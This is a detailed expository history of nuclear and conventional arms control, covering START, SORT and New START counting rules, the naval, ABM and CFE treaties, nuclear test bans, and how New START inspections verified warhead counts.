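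According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, the treaty let each side have up to 4,900 of its 6,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, with no more than 1,540 on heavy land-based missiles and 1,100 on mobile ones. Each side's missiles could lift no more than 3,600 tonnes in total. Only the Soviet Union had heavy missiles. They carried ten warheads each, so the limit allowed 154 of them, half the Soviet force of 308 and four more than the 150 that Brezhnev had refused in 1977.

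Under START I, bombers counted for much less than they could carry. The United States had the stronger bomber force and pushed for this discount, arguing that bombers take hours to arrive and so are poorly suited to a surprise attack. Mehuron's *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* lists an American force of 8,556 warheads that would have fitted under the treaty. Its missiles carried 4,856 warheads and its bombers could carry 3,700. The treaty counted ten warheads for each of the 93 B-52s, which carried cruise missiles, and one for each of the other 115 bombers. The bombers therefore counted as 1,045 warheads, and the whole force as 5,901.

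Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the outline of START II in June 1992. The treaty would have lowered the warhead ceiling, banned MIRVs on land, and counted bombers closer to their real loads. In Mehuron's version of the resulting American force, each of 500 Minuteman IIIs would have carried one warhead. The ban on land-based MIRVs followed the theory of strategic stability more closely than any other arms limitation measure, since a silo with one warhead is a poor target.

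But the ban would have affected the two countries differently, because Russia kept much of its force on land-based missiles with MIRVs, while the United States had more of its warheads on submarines. To reach 3,000 warheads under START II, Russia would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles that it could not afford. The Russian parliament approved the treaty only in 2000, with conditions, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The United States later removed the extra warheads from its silos anyway. By 2018, it had 400 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2018). Russia kept building land-based missiles with MIRVs.

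### SORT and New START: what a missile actually carries

SORT limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads but had no counting rules. Its text did not define a warhead, so each government could decide which weapons counted. The United States counted only "operationally deployed" warheads, meaning those on missiles or at bomber bases, and could put the rest in storage.

New START went back to detailed rules but changed what they measured. Each side counted the warheads actually on its deployed missiles, which inspectors could sample. START I had counted an empty silo as if it still held its missile. New START dropped this convention, according to the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, so a launcher without a missile counted only toward the separate ceiling of 800.

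The change in counting rules made the American arsenal look much smaller. In April 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* put the total at just under 6,000 warheads under START I's rules. The first count under New START, in February 2011, was 1,800, but American forces had changed little in between. START I counted each Trident II missile as eight warheads, although most carried about four, and it included launchers and bombers that the military had emptied or converted. The 74 percent drop between the two treaties' ceilings therefore overstates how much the forces shrank.

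The rule for bombers had the opposite effect. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime, so a count of actual loads would have given zero. The treaty instead counted each bomber as one warhead, a compromise the Arms Control Association calls "somewhat arbitrary". The Federation of American Scientists (2010), a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, estimated that this left about 450 American and 860 Russian weapons out of the total. In New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, a critic counted 44 American B-52s and 16 B-2s that could carry nuclear weapons. These bombers added 60 to the American total but could carry 1,136 weapons at full load. The critic also doubted that the treaty would require any cut in deployed warheads, since its limit of 1,550 is less than nine percent below the bottom of SORT's range.

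### Did the ceilings restrain anyone?

The usual criticism of these ceilings is that governments chose them to match what they already planned to do. In 1990, when START I was nearly complete, Norris and Cochran argued that the SALT negotiators had set launcher limits largely to fit existing programs, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had added more than 13,000 warheads since 1972. They described START I as "arms control without pain or sacrifice", saying it would mostly retire systems already due for retirement. They expected it to cut warheads by about a third, while officials spoke of half.

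Later treaties give this charge more support. President George W. Bush announced in November 2001 that the United States would go down to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, and SORT repeated those numbers six months later. When New START took effect, Russia was already under both main ceilings. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* reports 521 deployed Russian missiles and bombers against a limit of 700. Russia had 1,537 warheads against a limit of 1,550. It could have added 179 missiles and bombers and still complied. The United States did have to cut, and went from 882 deployed missiles and bombers in 2011 to 652 in 2018.

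The historian John Maurer thinks the treaties did have an effect, though not a peaceful one. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he links each purpose of arms control to a theory of what causes war. People who blame military lobbies want disarmament, people who blame particular weapons want stability, and people who blame aggressive states want an advantage over them. In *Competitive Arms Control*, Maurer uses newly opened archives to argue that Nixon, Kissinger and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, meant SALT to channel the competition toward areas where the United States was ahead. He has since recommended this approach to American negotiators. According to NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, his first rule is to avoid limits on technologies in which the United States has a decisive lead.

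The launcher figures fit Maurer's account well. The Soviet Union went from 333 land-based launchers in 1966 to 1,547 in 1972, adding about 200 a year, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 in 1967. The freeze therefore mainly restrained the Soviet Union, and it did not limit MIRVs. But the American advantage was short-lived, because the Soviet Union soon had more land-based MIRVs than the United States. The account also relies mainly on American records. Maurer notes that historians have few Soviet documents, so it is hard to say what Moscow thought it was gaining.

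The SALT II ceilings did more than record existing plans, because the United States had to give something up to stay under them. In 1985 it was observing the treaty without having ratified it. It had 550 Minuteman IIIs and was adding new Trident submarines with 24 tubes each. To stay under the ceiling of 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, the Navy retired an older submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, with its 16 tubes. Norris and Cochran's tables put the total at the end of that year at 1,198. Without the retirement it would have been 1,214. The sacrifice was small, since the submarine was more than twenty years old.

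The Soviet Union had 818 land-based missiles with MIRVs at full deployment, two under the limit of 820, so it may have negotiated a number that fitted its plans. But the missiles, above all the SS-18, could have carried more warheads than they did, so the treaty's limit of ten per missile mattered. Kieninger cites American intelligence projections from the 1970s of as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. The actual number was about 6,400, and it hardly changed between 1984 and 1989. Soviet submarine warheads kept rising in those years, from about 2,600 to 3,600, and bomber weapons doubled. American agencies often overestimated Soviet programs in the late 1970s, so the projections may have been too high, and the ceiling probably accounts for only part of the gap between the projected and actual numbers.

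Norris and Cochran agreed that SALT made the other side's forces more predictable. A planner who knew that the rival could have at most 308 heavy missiles, with at most ten warheads each, could prepare for a worst case of 3,080 warheads on those missiles. Without the limit on warheads per missile, the planner would have had to guess how many a missile of that size could carry.

Financial savings are harder to show. Kieninger finds that SALT I pushed the Nixon administration to spend more on strategic weapons, and MIRVs were attractive because they added warheads cheaply. Later treaties coincided with large savings, but Norris and Cochran thought the budgets were coming down anyway and could not have supported the existing forces. They did expect one clear saving from START I, because the retired warheads would supply so much plutonium and enriched uranium that neither country would need to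 make more for weapons.

### How far the end of the Cold War explains the cuts

The steep cuts began around 1990. In 1991 the United States had more than 10,000 deployed strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had about as many. By February 2018, under New START's counting rules, the United States had 1,350 and Russia had 1,444. *A Flagging Nuclear "Enterprise"* (Air Force Magazine, now Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) attributed the American decline since 1987 to arms control, political hostility toward nuclear weapons and budget cuts, but did not say how much each contributed.

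The timing of the cuts suggests that politics caused most of them. The strategic arsenal held by the Soviet Union, and later by Russia and the other states that inherited it, fell from 11,252 warheads at the end of 1990 to 8,032 at the end of 1994, according to Norris and Cochran's revised figures. START I did not take effect until December 1994, so about four-fifths of the decline up to 1996 came before the treaty was binding. The United States also acted early. On September 27, 1991, Bush announced that it would take its 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and the Air Force did so within a day.

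The treaty still shaped these early steps. Bush took off alert the missiles that START I had already marked for retirement, and said that after ratification the United States would eliminate them faster than the treaty's seven-year schedule. Without the treaty, each side might have taken weapons off alert and kept them, but START I required both to destroy or convert the launchers, which made the cuts slow and expensive to reverse.

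START II is a better test, because it never took effect. Both countries still went below its limit of 3,000 to 3,500 deployed warheads within a decade or so of its deadline. The treaty also banned land-based MIRVs. The United States, which could easily do without them, gave them up, but Russia, which relied on them, kept them. Warhead numbers fell without the treaty because neither government still wanted so many. Removing a weapon that one government still wanted would probably have taken a binding treaty.

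Weapons outside the treaties also declined. In the autumn of 1991 Bush and then Gorbachev promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections, and both countries dismantled thousands. Twenty years later the Federation of American Scientists could only estimate that Russia had between 3,700 and 5,400 of these weapons left. That range of 1,700 warheads was larger than the entire New START ceiling. Political change could shrink an arsenal without a treaty, but it left the other side unsure how many weapons remained.

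Relations between the United States and Russia were bad again after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but neither side exceeded New START's ceilings between 2018, when they took effect, and 2023, when Russia suspended the treaty. Both could have done so quickly. The United States could have added 800 warheads by putting three warheads instead of one on each of its 400 Minuteman IIIs. In September 2022, seven months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia had 1,549 warheads by the treaty's count, one fewer than the limit, and the United States had 1,420. Between 1972 and 1990, when relations were also hostile but the ceiling was on launchers, the two sides had added thousands of warheads. The ceiling on warheads probably explains part of the difference. But both countries were also replacing old missiles, and neither had announced plans for a larger force that the treaty prevented.

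## Other prized weapons: battleships, missile defences, tanks and nuclear tests

Governments have also agreed to cap prized weapons other than strategic nuclear arms, including battleships, missile defenses and tanks. Their limits on nuclear testing came closest to halting the development of a weapon.

### Battleships

After the First World War governments measured naval power in battleships, and the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning larger ones. In 1921 the United States alone was building 15, including battle cruisers, which were about as big but faster and more lightly armored. That November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 finished and unfinished ships to avoid an expensive arms race. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022),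 which surveys past arms control to judge what might work for military AI, notes that earlier agreements had mostly banned weapons for their cruelty or their danger to civilians.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, such as two ships for Britain, the five navies also promised not to start new battleships for ten years. The treaty combined a ceiling with a halt in construction, though navies could still modernize the ships they kept.

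Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would give way. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications in Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made it harder for them to fight a war near Japan.

The United States abandoned 11 of its 15 unfinished ships, completed two and turned two into aircraft carriers. It did not start another battleship until October 1937.

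The competition moved to smaller ships. The treaty capped each navy's total carrier tonnage, but it limited cruisers only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies treated that maximum as the standard design and built as many as they could afford. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on numbers, mainly because the Americans and the British wanted different kinds of cruiser. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and extended the halt on battleships to the end of 1936. Japan already had 12 such cruisers built or under construction. It then ordered four with smaller guns, which counted as light cruisers, and from 1939 replaced those guns with 8-inch ones.

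The ceiling on carriers also shaped the ships that navies built. By the mid-1930s the United States had committed about 120,000 of the 135,000 tons it was allowed, so the Navy designed its next carrier, the *Wasp*, at 14,700 tons to fit within the remainder.

Many Japanese officers had resented the 60 percent ratio from the start. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. The ceilings lapsed at the end of that year, and in 1937 Japan started the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty with an escalator clause that raised the limits if Japan stayed out.

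Naval limitation lasted 14 years by Scharre and Lamberth's count, and they class it as short-lived. It stopped the battleship race that the five governments had feared, but few admirals in 1922 expected carriers to matter more than battleships. The treaty let Japan convert a battle cruiser, the *Akagi*, and a battleship, the *Kaga*, into carriers, and both were among the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

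### Missile defenses

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, on the same day as the SALT I agreement. Each side feared that it would have to build many more missiles if the other could shoot them down. The treaty barred each side from defending its whole territory but allowed it two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each. A protocol of July 1974 cut this to one area.

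The Soviet Union kept its defense around Moscow, and Russia still operates one there. The United States chose to defend its missile silos in North Dakota. The site became fully operational on October 1, 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. After the Army shut it down in early 1976, the United States had no defense against long-range missiles for almost three decades, although the treaty permitted 100 interceptors.

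The treaty also banned the development and testing of defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began only with field tests, because neither side could see what went on in the other's laboratories. Reagan's missile defense program later led to a dispute over this clause. His administration claimed in 1985 that the treaty allowed tests of defenses based on new physical principles, such as lasers, and many of the original negotiators disagreed.

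The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one because it might help guide interceptors. American satellites found the radar in 1983. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, and the Soviets took the radar down.

The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice, as under SALT I. In the late 1990s the Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could put 100 interceptors in Alaska to defend against a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing terrorists and hostile states that might acquire missiles, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

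By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. That was fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed, but the treaty would have banned them because they were meant to protect the whole country. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on interceptors in space, which the treaty would also have banned.

While it lasted, the ABM Treaty restrained both countries more tightly than any limit on offensive missiles. It was easier to accept because the defenses of the time were expensive and worked poorly. The United States withdrew when it wanted a defense against a third country, a case the treaty was not written to address.

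### Tanks in Europe

In the 1980s the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had far more tanks in Europe than NATO. In 1988 NATO counted about 51,500 Pact tanks and 16,400 of its own. In January 1989 the Pact published figures that used its own definition of a tank and gave NATO nearly twice as many as NATO had claimed. The two alliances had held talks on troop cuts for more than a decade without result, partly because they could not agree on such figures.

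The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 countries signed in Paris in November 1990, set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No country could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined total, so the Soviet Union had to cut its tanks to 13,300 at most. Further limits applied to regions within the area, including the northern and southern flanks.

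The ceilings were far below what the Warsaw Pact had, and by November 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. No other ceiling in this history removed so many weapons. Before signing, however, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. It also reassigned some army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment did not count. Other signatories objected, and in June 1991 Moscow promised to count the naval units and to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons it had moved.

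The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect. The ceilings had given the two alliances equal totals, but by 2004 all of the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies had joined NATO. Russia also wanted more equipment in the Caucasus than the flank limits allowed, particularly for its war in Chechnya, and in 1996 the parties redrew the flanks to give it more room. In 1999 they agreed to replace the alliance totals with ceilings for each country. NATO members refused to ratify this version unless Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

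Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007, when it was below its overall ceilings, and formally withdrew in November 2023. The NATO members then suspended it as well. When Russia stopped complying, it had little wish for more tanks, but it objected to the limits on where it could put the ones it had and to a balance between two alliances, one of which no longer existed.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how a limit on AI development might end, covers eight earlier agreements, including the naval and ABM treaties. Finke (2026) found that none of them specified the conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose. Most instead have rules for early withdrawal. The ceilings on battleships, missile defenses and tanks all ended when one country left or stopped complying.

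### Nuclear tests

A country can build a simple atomic bomb without testing it, but tests are the surest way to develop smaller and more powerful warheads. If the nuclear powers stopped testing, they could keep their weapons but would find it much harder to improve them.

They first tried this in 1958. In March, after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop. The United States and Britain offered to stop at the end of October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin in Geneva. The Soviets tested twice more in November, and then all three stopped. They had no signed agreement and no means of inspection. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume, though it would give notice first. The Arms Control Association's tally shows how many tests took place around the moratorium.

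| Year | US tests | Soviet tests | British and French tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 |

Testing more than doubled in the year the moratorium began, as each side hurried to finish its experiments. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his scientists to prepare new tests, which began on September 1. All 59 Soviet tests that year took place in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviets but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following spring. The moratorium's participants had stopped testing for almost three years, but 1962 became the busiest year for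 tests in history. Nobody knows how many tests there would have been without a pause, so it is unclear how much of the rush was catching up and how much came from the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the country should never again stop testing without being ready to restart. They made readiness a condition of their support for the next agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests because seismographs could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a year to allow. The Soviets offered three, and the Americans wanted seven.

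Public protest over radioactive fallout helped bring about the treaty, which greatly reduced the fallout. But the treaty did little to slow weapons development because the nuclear powers kept testing underground, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by a federation of doctors opposed to nuclear war, points out. About three-quarters of all nuclear tests took place underground. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

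In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev agreed instead on a ceiling of 150 kilotons for underground tests, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, but both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit. They could still test as often as they liked. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and asked Reagan to join him, Reagan declined, and the Soviets resumed testing after about 18 months.

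Nuclear testing wound down as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union held its last test in the Arctic on October 24, 1990, setting off eight charges at once with a combined force of 70 kilotons, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. Britain last tested in 1991 and the United States in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium that President Clinton later extended. France held a final series of tests in 1995 and early 1996, partly to collect data for computer simulations. China tested until July 1996, two months before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature.

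That treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Negotiators in Geneva needed unanimity and India refused to agree, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote in September 1996. It can take effect only when 44 named countries, all with nuclear weapons or reactors, have ratified it. By November 2026, 35 had done so, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia cancelled its ratification in 2023 to match the US position.

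Although the treaty is not in force, testing has almost stopped. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's organization has built more than 90 percent of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that Russia still runs the 32 facilities on its territory and sends in their data. But the organization cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

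The halt suited the countries that had tested most. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests to China's 45, and it had the computers and laboratories to keep studying its warheads without exploding them. According to *Experts* (Losey, 2025), a Defense News report, specialists agree that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. Nuclear powers kept updating their warheads during the halt and built new missiles to carry them. They gave up tests when their designs were mature and their rivalry had eased, so the case is weaker evidence that they would halt a technology that was still advancing fast.

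The moratoria are now under strain. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile launches. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports that in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said Trump meant small explosions, to match those Yeaw accused Russia and China of carrying out in secret. Yeaw's main evidence was a magnitude 2.75 tremor that a station in Kazakhstan recorded in June 2020. China denies testing, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, found no unusual activity in satellite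 images of the Chinese test site. Floyd said that his network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that it can detect only explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It therefore can neither confirm nor rule out smaller tests.

In March an American official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). On September 30 the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off a chemical explosion under the Nevada desert to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Russia says it will respond in kind if the United States or anyone else tests. In Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, Floyd warned of a domino effect if nuclear tests resume. On November 19 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met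 in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks.

### How often the result is a ceiling

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to New START, and judge how each turned out. Their list is grouped below by the kind of restraint.

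| Kind of restraint | Attempts | Failed, short-lived or collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings on numbers or deployment | 4 | 3 |
| Limits on testing | 1 | 0 |
| Bans on making or having a weapon | 8 | 2 |
| Bans on placing weapons somewhere, such as in space | 4 | 0 |
| Bans on using a weapon | 16 | 4 |
| Rules on how to use a weapon | 3 | 2 |
| Limits on the spread of weapons to other countries | 4 | 0 |
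| Unwritten restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Limits on civilian ownership | 1 | 1 |

Only four of the 44 attempts were ceilings. Scharre and Lamberth record that three of them, the limits on navies, missile defenses and conventional forces, were short-lived or collapsed. They call the fourth, the limits on strategic nuclear weapons, successful, although warheads multiplied under the early limits.

These counts depend on how the treaties are grouped. The five agreements from SALT I to New START count as one attempt, and the three naval treaties as another. Counting each treaty separately would raise the number of ceilings to ten, but ceilings would still be a minority because some of the bans also cover several treaties.

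Great powers have more often capped than abolished the weapons they already had and relied on. They put ceilings on battleships, strategic missiles and tanks, and one on missile defenses so low that it was nearly a ban. They abolished one such weapon, intermediate-range missiles, in 1987. They failed to limit submarines, apart from a ceiling on tonnage between 1930 and 1936. Britain proposed a ban in 1921, but France and others refused. The rule that submarines must warn merchant ships before sinking them broke down in both world wars, because submarines had to surface to give the warning, which made them easy to sink. The ban on bombing undefended cities also broke down.

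Outright bans have worked better for weapons that armies could do without. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) explains this by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but governments banned chemical weapons because they were less useful. The paper adds that governments may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it, as with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed. A ceiling is therefore most likely once a weapon is in service, and a ban may be possible earlier. But governments are also reluctant to give up a new weapon before they know what it can do.

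A list of attempts to limit weapons leaves out those nobody tried to limit, and the treaties people remember are a selected sample of the attempts. No treaty has set a ceiling on armed drones, cyberweapons or stealth aircraft. Thirty-one countries tried to limit the size of armies at Geneva in 1932 and failed. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have never accepted a treaty ceiling on their arsenals, and the other two have had none since New START expired.

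When great powers have agreed to restrain a weapon they already relied on, they have therefore usually capped it rather than abolished it. But bans are more common among arms control agreements in general, and states have usually reached no agreement at all on the weapons they prize.

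## How the two sides checked each other's numbers

For the first sixteen years of strategic arms limitation, neither government let the other's inspectors near its missiles. Each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which the treaties call *national technical means*. The phrase is vague because Washington did not officially admit to having spy satellites until 1978. In 1955 the Soviet Union had rejected as spying President Eisenhower's proposal to let each side fly over the other's territory, but satellites later did much the same job without either side's permission.

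### What satellites could check

According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research before SALT went into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. To protect this method, the two governments promised in 1972 not to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them. The promise not to hide weapons did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

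SALT I limited launchers because satellites could count them. Later treaties required the two sides to make their weapons easier to count. Under SALT II, a bomber that carried long-range cruise missiles had to look different from one that did not, so the US Air Force added a curved fairing where the wings of its B-52Gs met the fuselage. Under START I, the Air Force cut up retired B-52s and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them.

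Some photographs were hard to interpret. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was digging silos of an unfamiliar design in its missile fields. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists them among the alleged breaches of SALT I, which banned new launchers. Soviet officials said the silos were underground launch control posts. American officials raised the matter in a private commission the two governments had set up for such disputes, gathered more intelligence, and eventually accepted this explanation.

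### What START I added

By the 1980s the Soviet Union was putting missiles on trucks and trains, which satellites could easily lose track of, and both sides wanted to limit warheads. START I therefore required each side to help the other check its numbers. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations and technical data, and kept the lists up to date.

They also shared *telemetry*, the measurements that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Engineers use it to see how the engines are burning and when the missile releases its warheads. A rival that picks it up can work out how much the missile can lift and how many warheads it has been tested with. The Soviet Union had encrypted much of its telemetry in the late 1970s. START I banned nearly all such encryption and required each side to hand over its recordings after a test.

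American monitors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk where Russia assembled mobile missiles, and counted them by checking what came out of the gate. START I also provided for nine kinds of on-site inspection and three kinds of exhibition, at which one side showed the other a weapon, according to the Heritage Foundation's *New START: Potemkin Village Verification*, a critique of the treaty's successor.

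Inspectors could look at a missile's warheads only to confirm that there were no more than the treaty attributed to that type, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. This led to years of argument, because the host could cover the warheads to hide their design, and a badly fitting cover might hide an extra warhead. To settle Russian doubts about the Trident II, the United States demonstrated a measuring device at its submarine base in Georgia in February 2005, according to the U.S. Defense Department. Russia held a similar demonstration for its SS-25 a year later. Inspectors could then compare the cover on any SS-25 with the measurements from that demonstration, and Defense Department records give the permitted difference as five percent.

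New START dropped the factory monitors and cut the inspections to two types because, according to the Arms Control Association, the negotiators wanted a system that was cheaper and easier to run. Instead, each side gave every missile and bomber a permanent serial number that the other side's inspectors could read. The two sides exchanged telemetry from at most five launches a year, since they no longer needed flight tests to work out how many warheads to count.

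### A New START inspection, step by step

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), the United States and Russia had 45 days after New START took effect to report their deployed warheads, missiles and launchers, and they updated the resulting database every six months. Between updates, they notified each other when a missile moved or a launcher changed status. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the rules for checking these declarations.

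The team landed at an agreed airport, and within four hours its leader named the base to inspect. Russia had one more hour to freeze the base. After that, nobody could remove a missile or any closed vehicle big enough to hold one, open a closed silo, or start putting warheads on missiles or taking them off. Russia then had to bring the team to the base within 24 hours.

At the base, the Russian escorts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and then the Americans chose one missile to inspect. The escorts could not know which missile the Americans would pick, so a false number for any of them could be caught.

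The inspectors then had to check that the escorts had taken them to the right silo. They used a satellite navigation receiver that belonged to Russia, but they had already tested it at two reference points near the airport, one of which they had chosen, and sealed it in a case. The reading had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude (12 seconds of latitude is about 370 meters).

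The inspectors could stand within 50 meters of the silo as its door opened. Russian crews usually had to remove the *front section*, the part of the missile that holds the warheads, and could take it to a nearby building. The inspectors could keep it in sight on the way and search the building for spare warheads. They then sealed or watched the exits while technicians inside removed the missile's nose cone and covered each warhead. The inspectors had been allowed to examine the covers beforehand. Each inspector then had 15 minutes to look at the front section from within five meters and count the covered shapes.

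If the escorts said one of the shapes was not a nuclear weapon, they had to prove it. They could use a neutron detector, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. They first measured the natural background at least 50 meters away, then set a threshold equal to that count plus four times its square root. With a background of 400 counts, the threshold was 400 + 4 × 20 = 480. Random counts vary by about the square root of their average, so a harmless object would exceed the threshold by chance only about once in 30,000 tests.

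Finally, the inspectors compared their count with the number the escorts had declared, and the missile's serial number with the database. If they wanted a photograph of something suspicious, a Russian escort took it with a Russian camera. They wrote any disagreement into a joint report, and the two governments could raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled disputes under the treaty.

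Each side could make up to ten inspections a year of this type, at operating bases, and eight of the other type, mostly at storage and repair sites. Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it was enough to make large-scale cheating risky. Suppose Russia had 450 deployed missiles and secretly put two extra warheads on 45 of them. If the Americans counted the warheads on ten missiles chosen at random, they would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one overloaded missile, and an 88 percent chance over two years. If Russia overloaded only five missiles, the chance in one year would be about 11 percent, but Russia would gain just ten warheads against a ceiling of 1,550. Edward Warner, who represented the American defense secretary in the negotiations, told senators that inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other could uncover discrepancies, according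 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

### The record and the blind spots

The State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that the United States and Russia each carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011. The department also reports that they held four exhibitions in the treaty's first year. Russia displayed a new mobile missile, and the United States displayed two types of bomber and a submarine that no longer carried ballistic missiles.

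By the tenth anniversary of New START's signing, in April 2020, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. They had averaged about six notifications a day and nearly the maximum of 36 inspections a year for both sides combined. They had also updated the full database 18 times, every March and September. The inspections stopped on April 1, 2020, because of the coronavirus, and never resumed. The notifications continued, and the total had reached 21,727 when the federation published *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* the following year.

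The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the treaty limited only deployed warheads, so inspectors never counted the thousands in storage, many of which could go back onto missiles. They also did not see short-range nuclear weapons or some of the new types that President Putin had announced, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defense research group CSBA, notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension than the five years agreed in 2021, conditional on Russia negotiating in good faith about these weapons.

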